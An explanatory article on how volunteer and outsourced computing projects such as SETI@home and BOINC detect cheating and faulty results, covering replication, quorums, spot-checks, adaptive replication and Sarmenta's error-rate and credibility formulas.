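# Ringers, Spot-Checks and Redundancy: Catching Cheats in Volunteer and Outsourced Computing

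## How computing work is given to strangers, and how it can be checked

Volunteer computing means running large scientific computations on computers that belong to members of the public. An owner installs a program that fetches pieces of work from a project's server and sends back the results. Outsourced computing is the paid version, in which the machines belong to contractors or a cloud provider. In both cases, whoever needs the results does not control the hardware that produces them and has to decide which ones to believe.

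Most volunteer projects run on BOINC, open-source software that began development at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002. Anderson, its lead developer, reported in *BOINC* (2019) that it had about 30 active projects and 700,000 participating devices at the end of 2018, with an average throughput of 93 petaFLOPS (93 million billion arithmetic operations a second). According to his *A brief history of BOINC* (2022), about 50 projects in all have used the software, and it has contributed to more than 1,000 research papers.

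Volunteer computing is cheap for the project because volunteers pay for their own machines and electricity. Anderson estimates that a typical large project spends about $100,000 a year on a few servers and a part-time administrator, and gets roughly one petaFLOPS in return. Renting the same capacity from Amazon would have cost $42 million a year by his estimate. Recomputing every result on rented machines would also cost $42 million a year, and recomputing just one in twenty would cost about $2.1 million, some twenty times the project's budget. The project must therefore either check very few results or have volunteers do most of the checking too.

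### The supervisor and the workers

In the standard model, a supervisor (also called a master, server or boss) splits the computation into tasks, hands them out, checks the results and, where money is involved, pays for them. A worker is any person or machine that takes a task and returns a result. *Volunteer Computing*, Sarmenta's 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a version in which the supervisor puts a batch of independent tasks into a pool. Workers draw from the pool in parallel, and once the supervisor has a result for every task, it prepares the next batch, possibly using the results of the last.

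How much error the supervisor can tolerate depends on the computation. A few scattered bad pixels do no harm in a rendered image. Sarmenta's opposite example is a computation of 10 batches with 100 tasks each, in which one wrong result ruins the entire computation. To keep the risk of that below 1%, the supervisor can accept no more than about one wrong result in 100,000.

Workers that stop responding are a minor problem. In Hadoop MapReduce, a system for spreading data processing over many machines, workers report regularly to a master, which gives a worker's task to another if the reports stop. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Scheideler and Werthmann, 2025) contrasts such crashes with the harder case of a worker that answers on time but wrongly. For that case, it deliberately assumes a strong adversary that controls every dishonest worker and knows everything that has happened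 so far. Random checking can still work because the adversary cannot predict the supervisor's future random choices.

In a few computations, a right answer is easy to recognize. In a search for an encryption key, the supervisor can test a claimed key by decrypting the message with it. But this only partly solves the problem, as Sarmenta observed, because almost every worker reports that its range of keys does not contain the right one, and the supervisor can verify that report only by searching the range again. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) treats this as normal for outsourced work: for many tasks, checking a result takes as much work as computing it.

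### Where wrong results come from

Some wrong results come from broken machines. The dangerous faults cause silent data corruption, in which a program runs to its normal end and reports no error but delivers a wrong output. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes how this happens in large data centers, contrary to programmers' usual assumption that a defective chip will crash or hang. The wrong output usually doesn't look broken, either. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a simulated data-center graphics processor across 63 small test programs. Only about 1% of the resulting corruptions were infinities or "not a number" values, which software could easily flag. For volunteers' machines, *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* reports on a test application run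 on several thousand internet hosts, many of which produced errors, though there were relatively few errors overall.

Other wrong results come from lazy workers, who skip work to raise their expected reward, not to do harm. Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, point out that any paid scheme gives workers an incentive to claim credit for work they never did. Some unpaid SETI@home volunteers also ran doctored software for a place on a leaderboard. Belenkiy and colleagues give the example of searching a stretch of radio-telescope data for a signal from alien life. A lazy worker can answer "no" every time without doing any work and almost always be right.

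A saboteur wants the supervisor to accept wrong results and is willing to take a loss to achieve this. Fines and lost pay may therefore not deter him, though they can limit how long he continues. He may also work with others, which lazy workers have less reason to do unless they can profit by agreeing on the same guess.

The traditional defense against bad data is a checksum, a short number computed from a block of data that almost always changes if the data changes. If a file is damaged on the way to the supervisor, it no longer matches its checksum. A related technique detects errors in the arithmetic itself. The program adds rows or columns of sums to its matrices and tests whether the sums still agree after the calculation. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) recommends this technique as a low-overhead complement to hardware safeguards, which have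 not stopped silent errors in the server fleets of Meta, Google and Alibaba.

These checks work against random faults because a fault that corrupts the data does not also correct the checksum, but a person can do both. Sarmenta describes how a saboteur could disassemble the program, find the routine that computes the checksum, and run it on any false result. The supervisor would then receive a bad result with a valid checksum. A lazy worker can use the same trick, or download software from someone who has already worked it out. Checksums still catch crude cheats, such as a worker who returns random data without touching the program. Sarmenta hoped to extend this protection by scrambling the program differently for each task, so that nobody could isolate the routine for long, but he had not built such a system. Digital signatures do not help either, because they establish who sent a result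 but not whether it is correct.

### Checks and incentives

The oldest alternative is replication. The supervisor gives the same task to several workers and accepts a result when a set number of them, called the quorum, return matching answers. Replication is very general because the supervisor doesn't need to know the right answer, but using it for every task at least halves the system's useful capacity. It also assumes that workers fail independently. Workers who collude deliberately violate that assumption, and Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, doubt that it holds in cloud computing, where machines often share the same hardware and software and so may share the same fault.

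A known-answer check is a planted task whose correct result the supervisor already knows. One such task can catch a worker who returns a wrong result, without a second worker having to repeat it. Supplying these tasks is difficult because the supervisor must first obtain the correct answers, and a worker who sees the same planted task twice may learn to recognize it.

Spot-checking means testing a random sample of a worker's results. The supervisor can randomly insert tasks whose answers it already knows, or recompute randomly chosen ordinary results after they arrive. Most results are accepted unchecked, so the method relies on catching workers who cheat rather than catching each error. Once the supervisor catches a cheat, it can discard everything that worker has sent.

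Rewards and fines change what the worker wants to do. If the expected fine for skipping a task outweighs the effort saved, a lazy worker does the task. *Distributed Computing with Payout*, by Golle and Stubblebine, bases its security scheme on the premise that participants want money. Checking is still needed, because a fine can only follow a detected error, but incentives can make a low rate of checking much more effective.

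One method avoids sampling altogether. The worker returns a mathematical proof that it ran the program correctly, which the supervisor can verify with far less computation than rerunning the program would take. Walfish and Blumberg surveyed working systems and found that, even for the types of computation best suited to the technique, the worker had to do 10 to 100 times as much computation as running the program alone would take. Running everything twice takes much less.

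### The chance of catching a cheat

Spot-checking rests on a short piece of probability. Four quantities describe the situation:

- q, the check rate, is the probability that the supervisor checks a given task.
- s, the sabotage rate, is the probability that a cheating worker falsifies a given task.
- n is the number of tasks the worker receives.
- f, the faulty fraction, is the share of workers who are saboteurs.

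Take one cheating worker and one task. The worker falsifies it with probability s, and the supervisor checks it with probability q. If the two choices are independent, the probability that both happen is qs, so the worker gets past that task safely with probability 1 − qs. To get past all n tasks he must be safe every time, which has probability (1 − qs)^n. The supervisor therefore catches him at least once with probability

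1 − (1 − qs)^n.

If the supervisor checks 5% of tasks and the worker falsifies 20% of them, each task has a probability qs of 0.01 of exposing him. He therefore gets through 300 tasks undetected with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. On average, the supervisor checks 15 of the 300 tasks and 3 of those are false, so the worker would need unusual luck to escape. If the faulty fraction f is 20%, a crowd of 1,000 workers includes 200 saboteurs, and about 10 of them would finish their 300 tasks undetected.

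The result is sensitive to how often the worker cheats. With q fixed at 5%, the chance of detection runs as follows:

| Sabotage rate s | 50 tasks | 300 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 14% | 39% |

Walfish and Blumberg object to auditing in general because a small sample finds errors only if errors are fairly common. When few results are checked, a worker who falsifies one in a hundred will probably complete a thousand tasks without being caught. So if one wrong result can ruin the computation, a low check rate does not protect against a saboteur who cheats rarely.

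The bottom row also applies to a worker who does no work and always guesses the most likely answer, which is right 99% of the time. Only wrong guesses can expose him, so his effective sabotage rate is 1%, and the supervisor has just a 14% chance of catching him within 300 skipped tasks. Making guessing harder is more sensible than checking more. Anderson suggests that the program return extra output that a worker cannot guess because it depends on the program's intermediate calculations.

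The formula depends on three assumptions. The history of these checks, from SETI@home to the testing of AI models, is largely about what happens when one of them does not hold.

The worker must not be able to tell which tasks the supervisor will check. Multiplying q by s is valid only if the worker's decision to cheat is independent of the supervisor's decision to check. Suppose the worker recognizes four checks out of five, does those tasks honestly, and falsifies 20% of the rest. The probability of detection per task drops from 0.01 to 0.002, and over 300 tasks the supervisor's chance of catching him falls from 95% to 45%. If he recognizes every check, that chance is zero however many checks there are, and he has a spotless record, which is arguably worse for the supervisor than no record.

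Checks can themselves be wrong. A planted answer may be mistaken, two colluding workers may submit the same wrong answer, and, as Anderson notes, two honest computers can return different but equally valid results because their processors and mathematical libraries differ. This last kind of error harms honest workers. If a check wrongly fails an honest worker 1% of the time, then over 300 tasks at a 5% check rate the worker has a 14% chance of at least one false accusation. A supervisor that expels workers at the first failed check would therefore lose about one honest worker in seven.

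A worker who is caught must also lose something, which is hard to arrange when anyone can join under any name. Sarmenta pointed out that a banned volunteer could open a new email account in minutes and return as someone else, and in the extreme case could join, submit one false result and leave. For that worker n is 1, so the chance of detection at a 5% check rate is 5%, and if caught he loses only an identity he was about to discard. Belenkiy and colleagues solve this problem by refusing a task to any worker whose balance could not cover the fine. The drawback is that honest newcomers must also put up credit before they can start, and the larger the fine, the fewer of them will do so.

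## SETI@home and BOINC: forged credit and doing tasks twice

SETI@home, which opened to the public in May 1999, searched recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico for artificial signals from space. A volunteer's computer downloaded a piece of the recording, analyzed it in its spare time and returned the results. Anderson, who wrote most of the software apart from the signal analysis, recalls that the number of volunteers passed a million amid the publicity after the launch, and that at one point they supplied more than 1,000 years of computer time a day. The project didn't pay volunteers, but it published a ranking of those who had processed the most work units (its name for tasks), and this was enough of a reward to attract cheats.

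### Forged work, 1999 to 2001

Belenkiy and colleagues describe two doctored versions of the client, the program that runs on the volunteer's machine. One, a patched client, did no computation and sent back bogus results. The other, an "optimized" client, produced outputs that the official client could not reproduce but that were otherwise indistinguishable from the official client's. Their 2008 account is second-hand and draws in part on an article David Molnar published in September 2000.

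Molnar had already described the problem to a reading group at MIT in March of that year. David Andersen's notes of the meeting, *The SETI@Home Protocol* (2000), mention several modified clients that were faster than the official one but less accurate. (Andersen is not SETI@home's David Anderson.) Their developers had not released the source code. Molnar also told the group that Microsoft had released a version for Windows NT to improve its own ranking, and that SETI@home had asked both Microsoft and the other developers to stop distributing their clients.

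The patched client was plainly a fraud, but the optimized client is harder to judge, because the machines that ran it did real work and their owners may well have thought they were helping. It may also have been the greater danger to the science. Dan Werthimer, the project's chief scientist, said that if a volunteer reported an alien signal, the staff would check the data themselves. Nobody was going to recheck results that reported no signal, so a fast but inaccurate client could miss a faint one without anyone noticing.

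On a mailing list for users of the NetBSD operating system, Wolfgang Rupprecht made an early suggestion to mix a few test cases with known answers into the work and discard every answer from a host that got them wrong. Seebach (2000), in *Re: seti clients going away*, replied that a modified client might pass any given set of test cases and still introduce errors on other inputs. The objection holds for the optimized client, since passing a test is weak evidence of correct results on inputs unlike the planted one, but not for the patched client, which would have failed almost any test. The MIT group had been looking for a work unit on which good and bad clients would give different answers, and had not found one.

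The group also discussed abolishing the ranking, as some other projects had done. That would have removed the lazy worker's motive to cheat. But the ranking helped attract volunteers and keep them interested, and a saboteur who wanted to forge or hide data would have cheated anyway.

In May 2001, Biersdorfer (2001) reported in the New York Times article *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* that cheats appeared to have tampered with fewer than 1% of the work units. But David Anderson, who coordinated the project, estimated that in some months half its resources had gone into finding them. The article does not specify whether he meant computing time, staff time or both. Werthimer, however, told Britt and Lloyd (2001) the same month, in *SETI@home Hacked, Crypto-Jocks to the Rescue*, that the cheats were a "minor nuisance", that 99.99% of volunteers were honest and that the tampering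 had not compromised the science.

These figures are compatible. The project had just signed up its three millionth user, so 0.01% of its volunteers would be about 300 people. To produce 1% of all work units, each would have to return 100 times the average, which is quite possible for someone whose client skips the computation. A problem affecting 1% of the work could also take up half the resources, because the project did not know which 1% it was, and processing every unit a second time uses half the available capacity however few of the results are false.

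Anderson told Biersdorfer that SETI@home ended up processing each piece of data several times, waiting for all the results and comparing them. Cheating was only part of his concern, because faulty hardware could also spoil a result. SpaceNews explained that SETI@home could repeat the work because it had 2.7 million members and could send each data set to several of them, an option that companies did not have.

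The staff also threw out the cheats' work and canceled their accounts, but anyone could sign up again under another name. This made deterrence weak, so the project had to rely almost entirely on comparing results to protect them. Comparison was well suited to this because replicating every task sets the check rate q, defined in the previous section, to 1, so a single false result is enough to expose a cheat who works alone. He also gains nothing by learning to recognize checks, because every task is one. However, colluding workers can still outvote an honest one.

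### How BOINC accepts a result

The original SETI@home client combined the scientific analysis with the code that fetched and returned work, so all volunteers had to install a new version whenever the analysis changed. Anderson wrote BOINC to separate the two, and any project could then use BOINC to compare results.

In BOINC's vocabulary, a job is a piece of work and an instance is one copy of it, sent to one computer. For each job the project sets a quorum, a number of copies to create at the start and a deadline. As Anderson describes it, the job then goes through these steps:

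1. The server creates the first copies, at least as many as the quorum, and sends them out. Before each dispatch it checks whether the same volunteer has already received a copy of the job, and if so it picks another job for him.
2. If a copy has not come back by the deadline, the server treats it as lost and creates a new one.
3. Once enough copies have finished to make up the quorum, a program called the validator compares their outputs. If a strict majority are equivalent, the validator selects one of them as the canonical result, and the project takes that as the correct answer.
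4. If there is no such majority, the server sends out another copy and the validator tries again. The job fails if the number of finished copies passes a set limit without agreement, which can happen when a program gives different results on every run. A separate limit stops jobs that keep crashing.
5. The server grants credit for results that match the canonical one. It keeps the canonical output until every outstanding copy is settled, so that a volunteer who reports late can still have his result checked and earn his credit.

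With a quorum of two, both results must match. If they don't, a third computer's result usually decides between them. With a quorum of three, two matching results are enough.

Copies beyond the second add little work when errors are rare. If 1% of results are wrong and wrong results never match, about 2% of jobs with a quorum of two need a third copy, compared with 36% if 20% of results are wrong. Every job needs a second copy, which always accounts for most of the extra work.

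### Credit claims as a target

A project's jobs may take an hour or several months, so BOINC grants credit for the estimated number of arithmetic operations rather than the number of completed jobs. Its developers named the unit of credit the Cobblestone, after their colleague Jeff Cobb. According to Anderson, projects publish their credit data, independent websites add up each volunteer's total across projects, and teams from companies, universities and countries compete for credit. Volunteers also based a cryptocurrency, Gridcoin, on it.

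A volunteer can cheat this system by returning a correct result, which the validator accepts, but overstating the work that went into it. Some projects can prevent this. If every job does the same computation, the project can time it once and grant a fixed amount of credit per job. If a program repeats the same loop an unpredictable number of times, the project can grant credit for each repetition.

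Other programs are less regular, and for these the server has to work from what each machine reports. Anderson gives the starting point as a "peak FLOP count", the number of operations the machine could have performed in the time it spent on the job:

peak FLOP count = sum over processors of (running time × share of the processor used × peak speed)

The server adjusts this count for the efficiency of the program version and of the particular host, so that similar jobs earn about the same credit on any machine. The adjusted count is the claimed credit. If several volunteers did the same job, the server grants each of them a weighted average of their claims, using a formula that limits the effect of outliers. With a plain average, if one volunteer claimed 10 units and the other 1,000, each would receive 505.

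This correction needs a second claim for comparison. Rosetta@home, a project that studies how proteins fold, had none in 2005 because it used a quorum of one. On Christmas Day that year, Willy, who ran the statistics site BOINCstats, noticed an absurdly high total at the top of Rosetta's ranking. In *BIG credit problem! User has a zillion credits!* (Willy, 2005), he asked the project to correct the total and meanwhile set the user's credit to zero on his own site. In the discussion that followed, a participant called River~~ wrote that any project without redundancy to check credit claims had a "trivially easy exploit", but declined to publish it.

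River~~ proposed a ceiling on the credit for one task. Willy asked what a plausible figure would be, since it would differ for every user. A ceiling would also catch only greedy or careless cheats. Another participant, who had left the project two weeks earlier over the fairness of its statistics, pointed out that someone who claimed 20 or 30% too much would be undetectable. The absurd total was probably not an attempt to cheat. A project administrator blamed a bug and removed the machine from the project.

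Participants disagreed about how much forged credit mattered. One wrote that he was there for the science and didn't mind people cheating on credit as long as they weren't cheating the science. Another replied that much of the computing power came from people who competed for credit, and that they became less willing to contribute once credit meant nothing. If he was right, forged credit reduces a project's computing power even when every result is sound.

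A quorum of one also means that there is no second scientific result to compare with the first. Some projects can check results in other ways. Anderson mentions that a physical simulation can be tested for conservation of energy and a stable final configuration. Such a test shows that a result is physically possible, but it doesn't show that the program produced it.

### When honest machines disagree

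Honest computers can return different results for the same task because they round numbers differently. A computer stores an ordinary number to about 16 significant digits and rounds after each operation. If it adds 1 to 10^16 and then subtracts 10^16, the 1 is lost in rounding and the answer is 0, but if it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Processors, compilers and mathematical libraries differ in how they order and round these operations.

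Projects can sometimes prevent these differences. Anderson cites McIntosh and colleagues, who obtained bit-identical results from FORTRAN programs on all the major platforms by carefully choosing compilers, compiler settings and libraries. Most projects cannot count on this, so their remedy depends on how small errors affect the program's results.

In a numerically stable program, small rounding differences change the final result only slightly. The project can then supply a validator that makes a fuzzy comparison, accepting two results as equivalent if corresponding values agree within a set tolerance. Setting the tolerance takes judgment, because honest volunteers lose credit if it is too tight, while a loose one lets through clients that run faster by computing less accurately.

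No tolerance works for an unstable program, because one wide enough to accept every correct result would accept almost anything. In a simulation of moving molecules, a tiny difference in one position changes the next collision, which changes the one after it. If the difference doubles at each step, a discrepancy in the sixteenth digit grows as large as the quantity itself in about 53 steps. Anderson says that different computers can return very different results for such simulations, all equally correct.

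Michela Taufer ran into this problem at Predictor@home, the first project to use BOINC, and devised the solution, which BOINC calls homogeneous redundancy. The server sorts computers into classes whose members produce identical results for a given program. After sending one copy of a job to a machine, it sends the remaining copies only to machines in the same class. Anderson describes two ready-made classifications, a coarse one by operating system and processor manufacturer and a finer one that also uses the processor model. Within a class, the validator can compare output files byte for byte.

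The drawback is that fewer machines can check each result. In 2018, 85% of the desktops and laptops in volunteer computing ran Windows, while Macs and Linux machines made up about 7% each. If the first copy of a job goes to a Linux machine, only that 7% can confirm the result, and fewer still under the finer classification. Machines of the same kind are also more likely to share a fault and return the same wrong answer.

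Results can also disagree because copies of a job ran on different versions of the program. A version for graphics processors (GPUs) and one for ordinary processors may both be valid yet give results that cannot be compared. BOINC has a setting called homogeneous app version that makes every copy of a job run on the same version. SETI@home had 86 versions for only two applications.

Volunteers had written many of those 86 themselves. If a BOINC project publishes its source code, volunteers may build their own clients. In 2000 SETI@home asked people to stop distributing modified clients, but it later adopted many of the volunteers' versions as its own. Replication makes homemade clients much less risky than they were, because the validator compares outputs and the project doesn't have to trust the program that produced them. Projects that allow homemade clients usually publish a few reference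 jobs with their correct outputs so that volunteers can test what they have built. These are known-answer checks, but they can't catch cheats because the answers are public.

### Faults and fraud

When results for the same task differ, the validator cannot distinguish forgery from a client error or an overheated chip, so a project's rate of invalid results is a poor guide to how many of its volunteers are cheating.

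Figures from Einstein@Home, which looks for gravitational waves and pulsars, suggest that hardware and software cause many invalid results. In *Quorum of one?*, a thread on the project's forum, a staff member who signs as BM reported that one of the project's pulsar searches had a rate of invalid results 20 times as high as the other searches. That search did much of its computing on GPUs, which he described as numerically less reliable than ordinary processors. GPU owners are unlikely to cheat 20 times as often as other people. One volunteer blamed gamers who overclock their cards, running them faster than the manufacturer intended, and assume that a card that doesn't crash in a game is good enough for science.

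Ordinary processors sometimes did badly too. Another volunteer used the project's status page to put the invalid rate of one search that ran on them at around 20%, higher than he had expected. These are forum remarks, and the 20% may include results that failed for reasons other than a wrong number. Still, it is far above the low overall rate in *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids*, so the rate evidently varies a great deal with the program and the machine.

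SETI@home canceled the accounts of people it had identified as cheats. If it had done so every time a volunteer's result did not match another's, it would have expelled many honest people with faulty graphics cards. BOINC normally gives no credit for an invalid result but lets the volunteer go on working.

### Trusting a host that has earned it

Most computers return correct results nearly all the time, and for those machines the second copy is usually wasted.

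BOINC reduces duplicate work through adaptive replication. For each host, the server counts N, the number of consecutive results that have passed a comparison with another machine's. While N is small, the server replicates all of the host's jobs. Once N passes a threshold, it replicates only some of them, chosen at random, and the probability of replication falls toward zero as N grows. The server keeps a separate count for each version of the program on each host, because a computer may have a reliable processor but an unreliable GPU. If the server replicates one in twenty of a trusted host's jobs, each accepted result takes about 1.05 computations on average instead of 2.

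Anderson says that the method can keep the share of wrong results low, even with malicious volunteers, for a small loss of throughput. He does not give the exact rule for the probability, but a simple one shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose that once N exceeds 10, the server replicates a host's jobs with probability 10/N. A saboteur returns correct results until N reaches 100, then falsifies everything. His count rises only when the server replicates a job, so he needs about 500 correct results to reach 100. The server then replicates one job in ten, and on average it accepts 9 false results, less than 2% of everything he has sent in, before a comparison exposes him.

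If the saboteur waits until N reaches 1,000, he must first return about 50,000 correct results. He then gets an average of 99 false ones accepted, or 0.2% of his total. Waiting longer lowers the share of his results that are false, but makes his eventual burst of false results larger. This works out well for a project that can tolerate a few scattered errors. If one wrong result would ruin the computation, it makes no difference whether the project accepts 9 false results or 99.

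The server may also treat an unreliable machine as reliable. A host that gets 2% of its results wrong has an 82% chance of producing 10 correct ones in a row. The server then starts checking fewer of its results, until it happens to replicate a bad one. Adaptive replication also brings back a weakness that full replication had removed, because a cheat who can tell which of his jobs have a second copy can safely falsify the others.

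Projects differ on whether the saving is worth it. The Clean Energy Project, a search for new solar-cell materials on IBM's World Community Grid, reduced its quorum from two to one for hosts it considered reliable, with occasional random double checks. An Einstein@Home volunteer asked on the project's forum why it could not do the same, reasoning that two reliable hosts must very rarely disagree about a valid result.

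BM answered that the scientific collaboration behind the gravitational-wave search had discussed the idea at least twice and voted strongly against it each time. A newer search for pulsars was not yet reliable enough for the staff to accept its results without comparison. The GPU search produced many invalid results, and astronomers used its output directly to choose what to observe again, so the project wanted more certainty about each result than a host's good record could give.

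## Sarmenta's spot-checks, blacklists and credibility scores

Einstein@Home's scientists decided that a host's good record could not replace a second copy. In 2001, before BOINC existed, Sarmenta had tried to calculate how much trust such a record justifies. He calculated in one chapter of his thesis how many wrong results a supervisor will accept under each kind of checking, and how much extra work the checking takes.

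In Sarmenta's model, a job runs in batches and all workers are equally fast. Saboteurs falsify tasks at the same rate s, each independently of the others. If two saboteurs falsify the same task, their wrong answers match, which is the worst case for voting. The error rate is the share of accepted results that are wrong at the end of a batch, and the slowdown is the running time with checks divided by the running time without them. The supervisor need not know the faulty fraction f exactly but must assume an upper limit for it, and Sarmenta gives no guarantee if the true fraction is higher.

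### Voting

Suppose the supervisor collects 2m − 1 results for each task and accepts the answer that at least m of them share. Let φ be the fault rate, the probability that any one result is wrong, which is f times s in this model. The supervisor accepts a wrong answer whenever m or more of the results are wrong, so the error rate is

Σ (from j = m to 2m − 1) C(2m − 1, j) × φ^j × (1 − φ)^(2m − 1 − j)

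where C(2m − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose which j results are the wrong ones. With three votes, m is 2 and the sum has two terms, one for exactly two wrong results and one for three. At a fault rate of 20% these are 9.6% and 0.8%, so the error rate is 10.4%. The supervisor has had every task done three times and has only about halved the errors. Even with eleven votes, more than 1% of accepted answers are wrong.

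Voting works much better when faults are rare. At a fault rate of 1%, three votes reduce the error rate to 0.03% and five votes to 0.001%. Voting therefore worked well for hardware, where faults are rare, but works poorly when a fifth of the workers are hostile.

The supervisor can save some work by stopping as soon as m results match. The error rate stays the same, and the average number of copies falls to around m/(1 − φ). But m has to be at least 2, because a single result has nothing to match. Voting therefore at least doubles the work, even for a project that has few errors and needs only slightly fewer.

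### Spot-checks with backtracking and blacklisting

Sarmenta's alternative was to test the workers. With probability q, the supervisor gives a worker a task whose correct result it already knows or will check afterwards. If the worker gets it wrong, the supervisor discards everything the worker has returned in that batch (backtracking) and never uses that worker again (blacklisting). When q is 10%, the supervisor hands out 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, tasks for every useful one.

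With these rules, the only wrong results left at the end of a batch come from saboteurs who passed every check. A saboteur who receives n tasks survives with probability (1 − qs)^n, as the first section showed. Saboteurs who survive therefore make up f(1 − qs)^n of the original crowd, while honest workers, who all survive, make up 1 − f. Dividing the first by the total gives the chance that a surviving worker is a saboteur. Since he falsifies a share s of his results, the error rate is

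sf(1 − qs)^n / [(1 − f) + f(1 − qs)^n].

Take f = 20%, q = 10% and n = 50:

| Sabotage rate s | Error rate without checks | Error rate with spot-checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.37% |

The saboteur who falsifies everything does very little damage, because he almost never survives. The one who falsifies 2% of his tasks nearly always survives but has few false results to show for it. The worst case lies in between. Sarmenta found no exact formula for it, so he replaced the denominator with 1 − f, which makes the error rate look slightly higher than it is. The saboteur then wants to maximize s(1 − qs)^n, and setting the derivative to zero gives

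s = 1/(q(n + 1)),

or 19.6% in this example. (If the formula gives more than 1, his best choice is to falsify everything.) Putting this value back gives a limit on the error rate that holds for every s:

error rate < f/(1 − f) × 1/(qne),

where e is about 2.718. In the example the limit is 1.8%.

Because n is in the denominator, a longer batch has a lower error rate, but the expected number of errors stays the same. A saboteur who chooses s well plans about 1/q false results, or ten at a check rate of 10%, and spreads them over the batch. He has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of escaping every check, so the supervisor accepts on average 1/(qe), or about 3.7, of his false results, whatever the value of n. If 40 of 200 workers are saboteurs, they can place roughly 150 wrong results in a batch of 10,000 tasks, an error rate of 1.5%. The same number in a batch of a million tasks is an error rate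 of 0.015%. An image can tolerate 150 bad pixels, but a longer batch doesn't help a computation that fails on a single wrong result.

Spot-checks do not need an honest majority. In Sarmenta's simulations, with 70% of the workers acting as saboteurs and a check rate of 10%, the error rate stayed at or below about 4.5%. Three-way voting with the same workers would accept the wrong answer 78% of the time if the saboteurs always lied.

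He also ran a small test on real machines, using Bayanihan, a system he had built that let people volunteer by opening a web page. Five honest computers and up to seven saboteurs drew a fractal image. With five saboteurs, voting that required two matching results gave an error rate of 50%, while spot-checks at a rate of 20% gave 4%. The spot-checks also made better use of the honest machines, although the saboteurs could return under a new name one second after the server caught them. But these saboteurs falsified every task, and the table shows that saboteurs who do this are the easiest to catch.

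Machines that rarely err must complete many tasks before spot-checks have any effect. *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* applies Sarmenta's formula to measurements from about 600 volunteers' computers. About 35% of the computers returned at least one corrupt result in three months, and the paper takes 0.3% as the error rate of such a machine. It estimates that, at a check rate of 10%, every worker would have to complete more than 5,300 tasks to bring the overall error rate down to 1 in 100,000. At a day per task, that would take 14.5 years of computing. The same inputs in the formula above give about 17,000 tasks, or 46 years, so the paper's estimate is too optimistic. Voting with two matching results would reach about the same error rate immediately, but would take twice as much computing.

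Most of the machines that made errors were not saboteurs, and the same measurements show that blacklisting every one of them would have reduced the project's throughput by about 40%. Blacklisting only the worst tenth would have removed 70% of the errors and reduced throughput by less than 5%.

### Coming back under a new name

Blacklisting works only if the supervisor can recognize someone it has banned, and Sarmenta doubted that a volunteer project could. A banned volunteer could easily open a new email account. Banning an IP address would soon stop working too, because many internet providers gave customers a new one each time they dialed in. A project could require a home address and telephone number, but that would probably drive away many well-meaning volunteers.

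Suppose, then, that a saboteur does at most l tasks under each name before he leaves and signs up again, and that if the supervisor catches him sooner he returns at once. Sarmenta treats each stay as a short batch of its own. Only the false results since his last capture count, because backtracking has removed the earlier ones. The error rate is then bounded by approximately

f/(ql).

With f = 20% and q = 10%, this gives 4% for a saboteur who stays for 50 tasks and 20% for one who stays for 10, which is no better than having no checks. Longer batches also no longer help the supervisor, because the formula no longer includes n and the saboteur chooses l.

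Most of the remedies Sarmenta suggests are meant to increase l. A project can make new identities harder to get, or delay newcomers. If newcomers have to wait until the next batch, a saboteur gains nothing by leaving early, and the error rate returns to what it was with blacklisting. This is practical only for short batches, because honest newcomers have to wait too.

Another remedy is for the supervisor to keep sending tasks to a saboteur it has caught and ignore the results, so that he does not know when to change his name. Sarmenta guessed that this would reduce the bound by another factor of e, to f/(qle), but he had not proved it. The supervisor needs few resources beyond those for sending the tasks, since the saboteur supplies the electricity to run them.

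### Credibility

Voting and spot-checks work well together as long as blacklisting is enforced. Spot-checks lower the fault rate, and voting then raises that lower rate to a power. If spot-checks make individual results ten times as reliable, voting that requires two matching results becomes about 100 times as reliable, and voting that requires three becomes about 1,000 times as reliable. Without blacklisting, Sarmenta's simulated error rates were higher than this calculation predicted, and he could not explain why.

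Sarmenta's solution was to have the supervisor estimate, for each task, the probability that the best answer so far is right, instead of fixing the number of votes in advance. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold, the supervisor sends the task to another worker. With a threshold of 99.9%, on average at most one accepted answer in 1,000 will be wrong, provided the estimates are accurate.

The estimate starts with the worker. A newcomer's results are right with probability 1 − f, since he may be a saboteur. After he has passed k checks, and if blacklisting works, Sarmenta gives him a credibility of

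1 − f/(1 − f) × 1/(ke).

This follows from the same argument as the bound on spot-checks, with the k checks the worker has actually passed in place of the qn he could expect. If banned workers can return, the formula becomes

1 − f/k.

This estimate is less rigorous. The supervisor doesn't know the sabotage rate s, so Sarmenta takes 1/k as a reasonable guess, because a saboteur with that rate would last about k checks on average.

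The supervisor then combines the workers' credibilities. It groups the matching results for a task and calculates the chance that one group is right and all the others wrong. It divides this by the total probability of everything that could have produced the same results, including the possibility that every answer is wrong. With f at 20%, a threshold of 99.9% and the second formula, some typical cases look like this:

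| Results for the task so far | Chance that the best answer is right | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a worker with no passed checks | 80% | Send the task to another worker |
| One, from a worker with 200 passed checks | 99.9% | Accept |
| Two that disagree, from workers with 6 passed checks each | 49% | Send the task to another worker |
| Two that agree, from workers with 6 and 125 passed checks, against one from a worker with 3 | 99.92% | Accept |

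In the last row, the two workers who agree have credibilities of 0.967 and 0.998, and the third has 0.933. The chance that the pair is right and the third worker wrong is 0.967 × 0.998 × 0.067, or about 0.0643. The chance that the pair is wrong and the third worker right is about 0.00005, and the chance that all three are wrong is smaller still. Dividing 0.0643 by the sum of these three chances gives 99.92%.

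The system thus accepts a trusted worker's result without a second copy, and repeats a disputed task until one result is credible enough. BOINC's adaptive replication is similar, but it relies on a host's run of valid results instead of k, the number of spot-checks a worker has passed.

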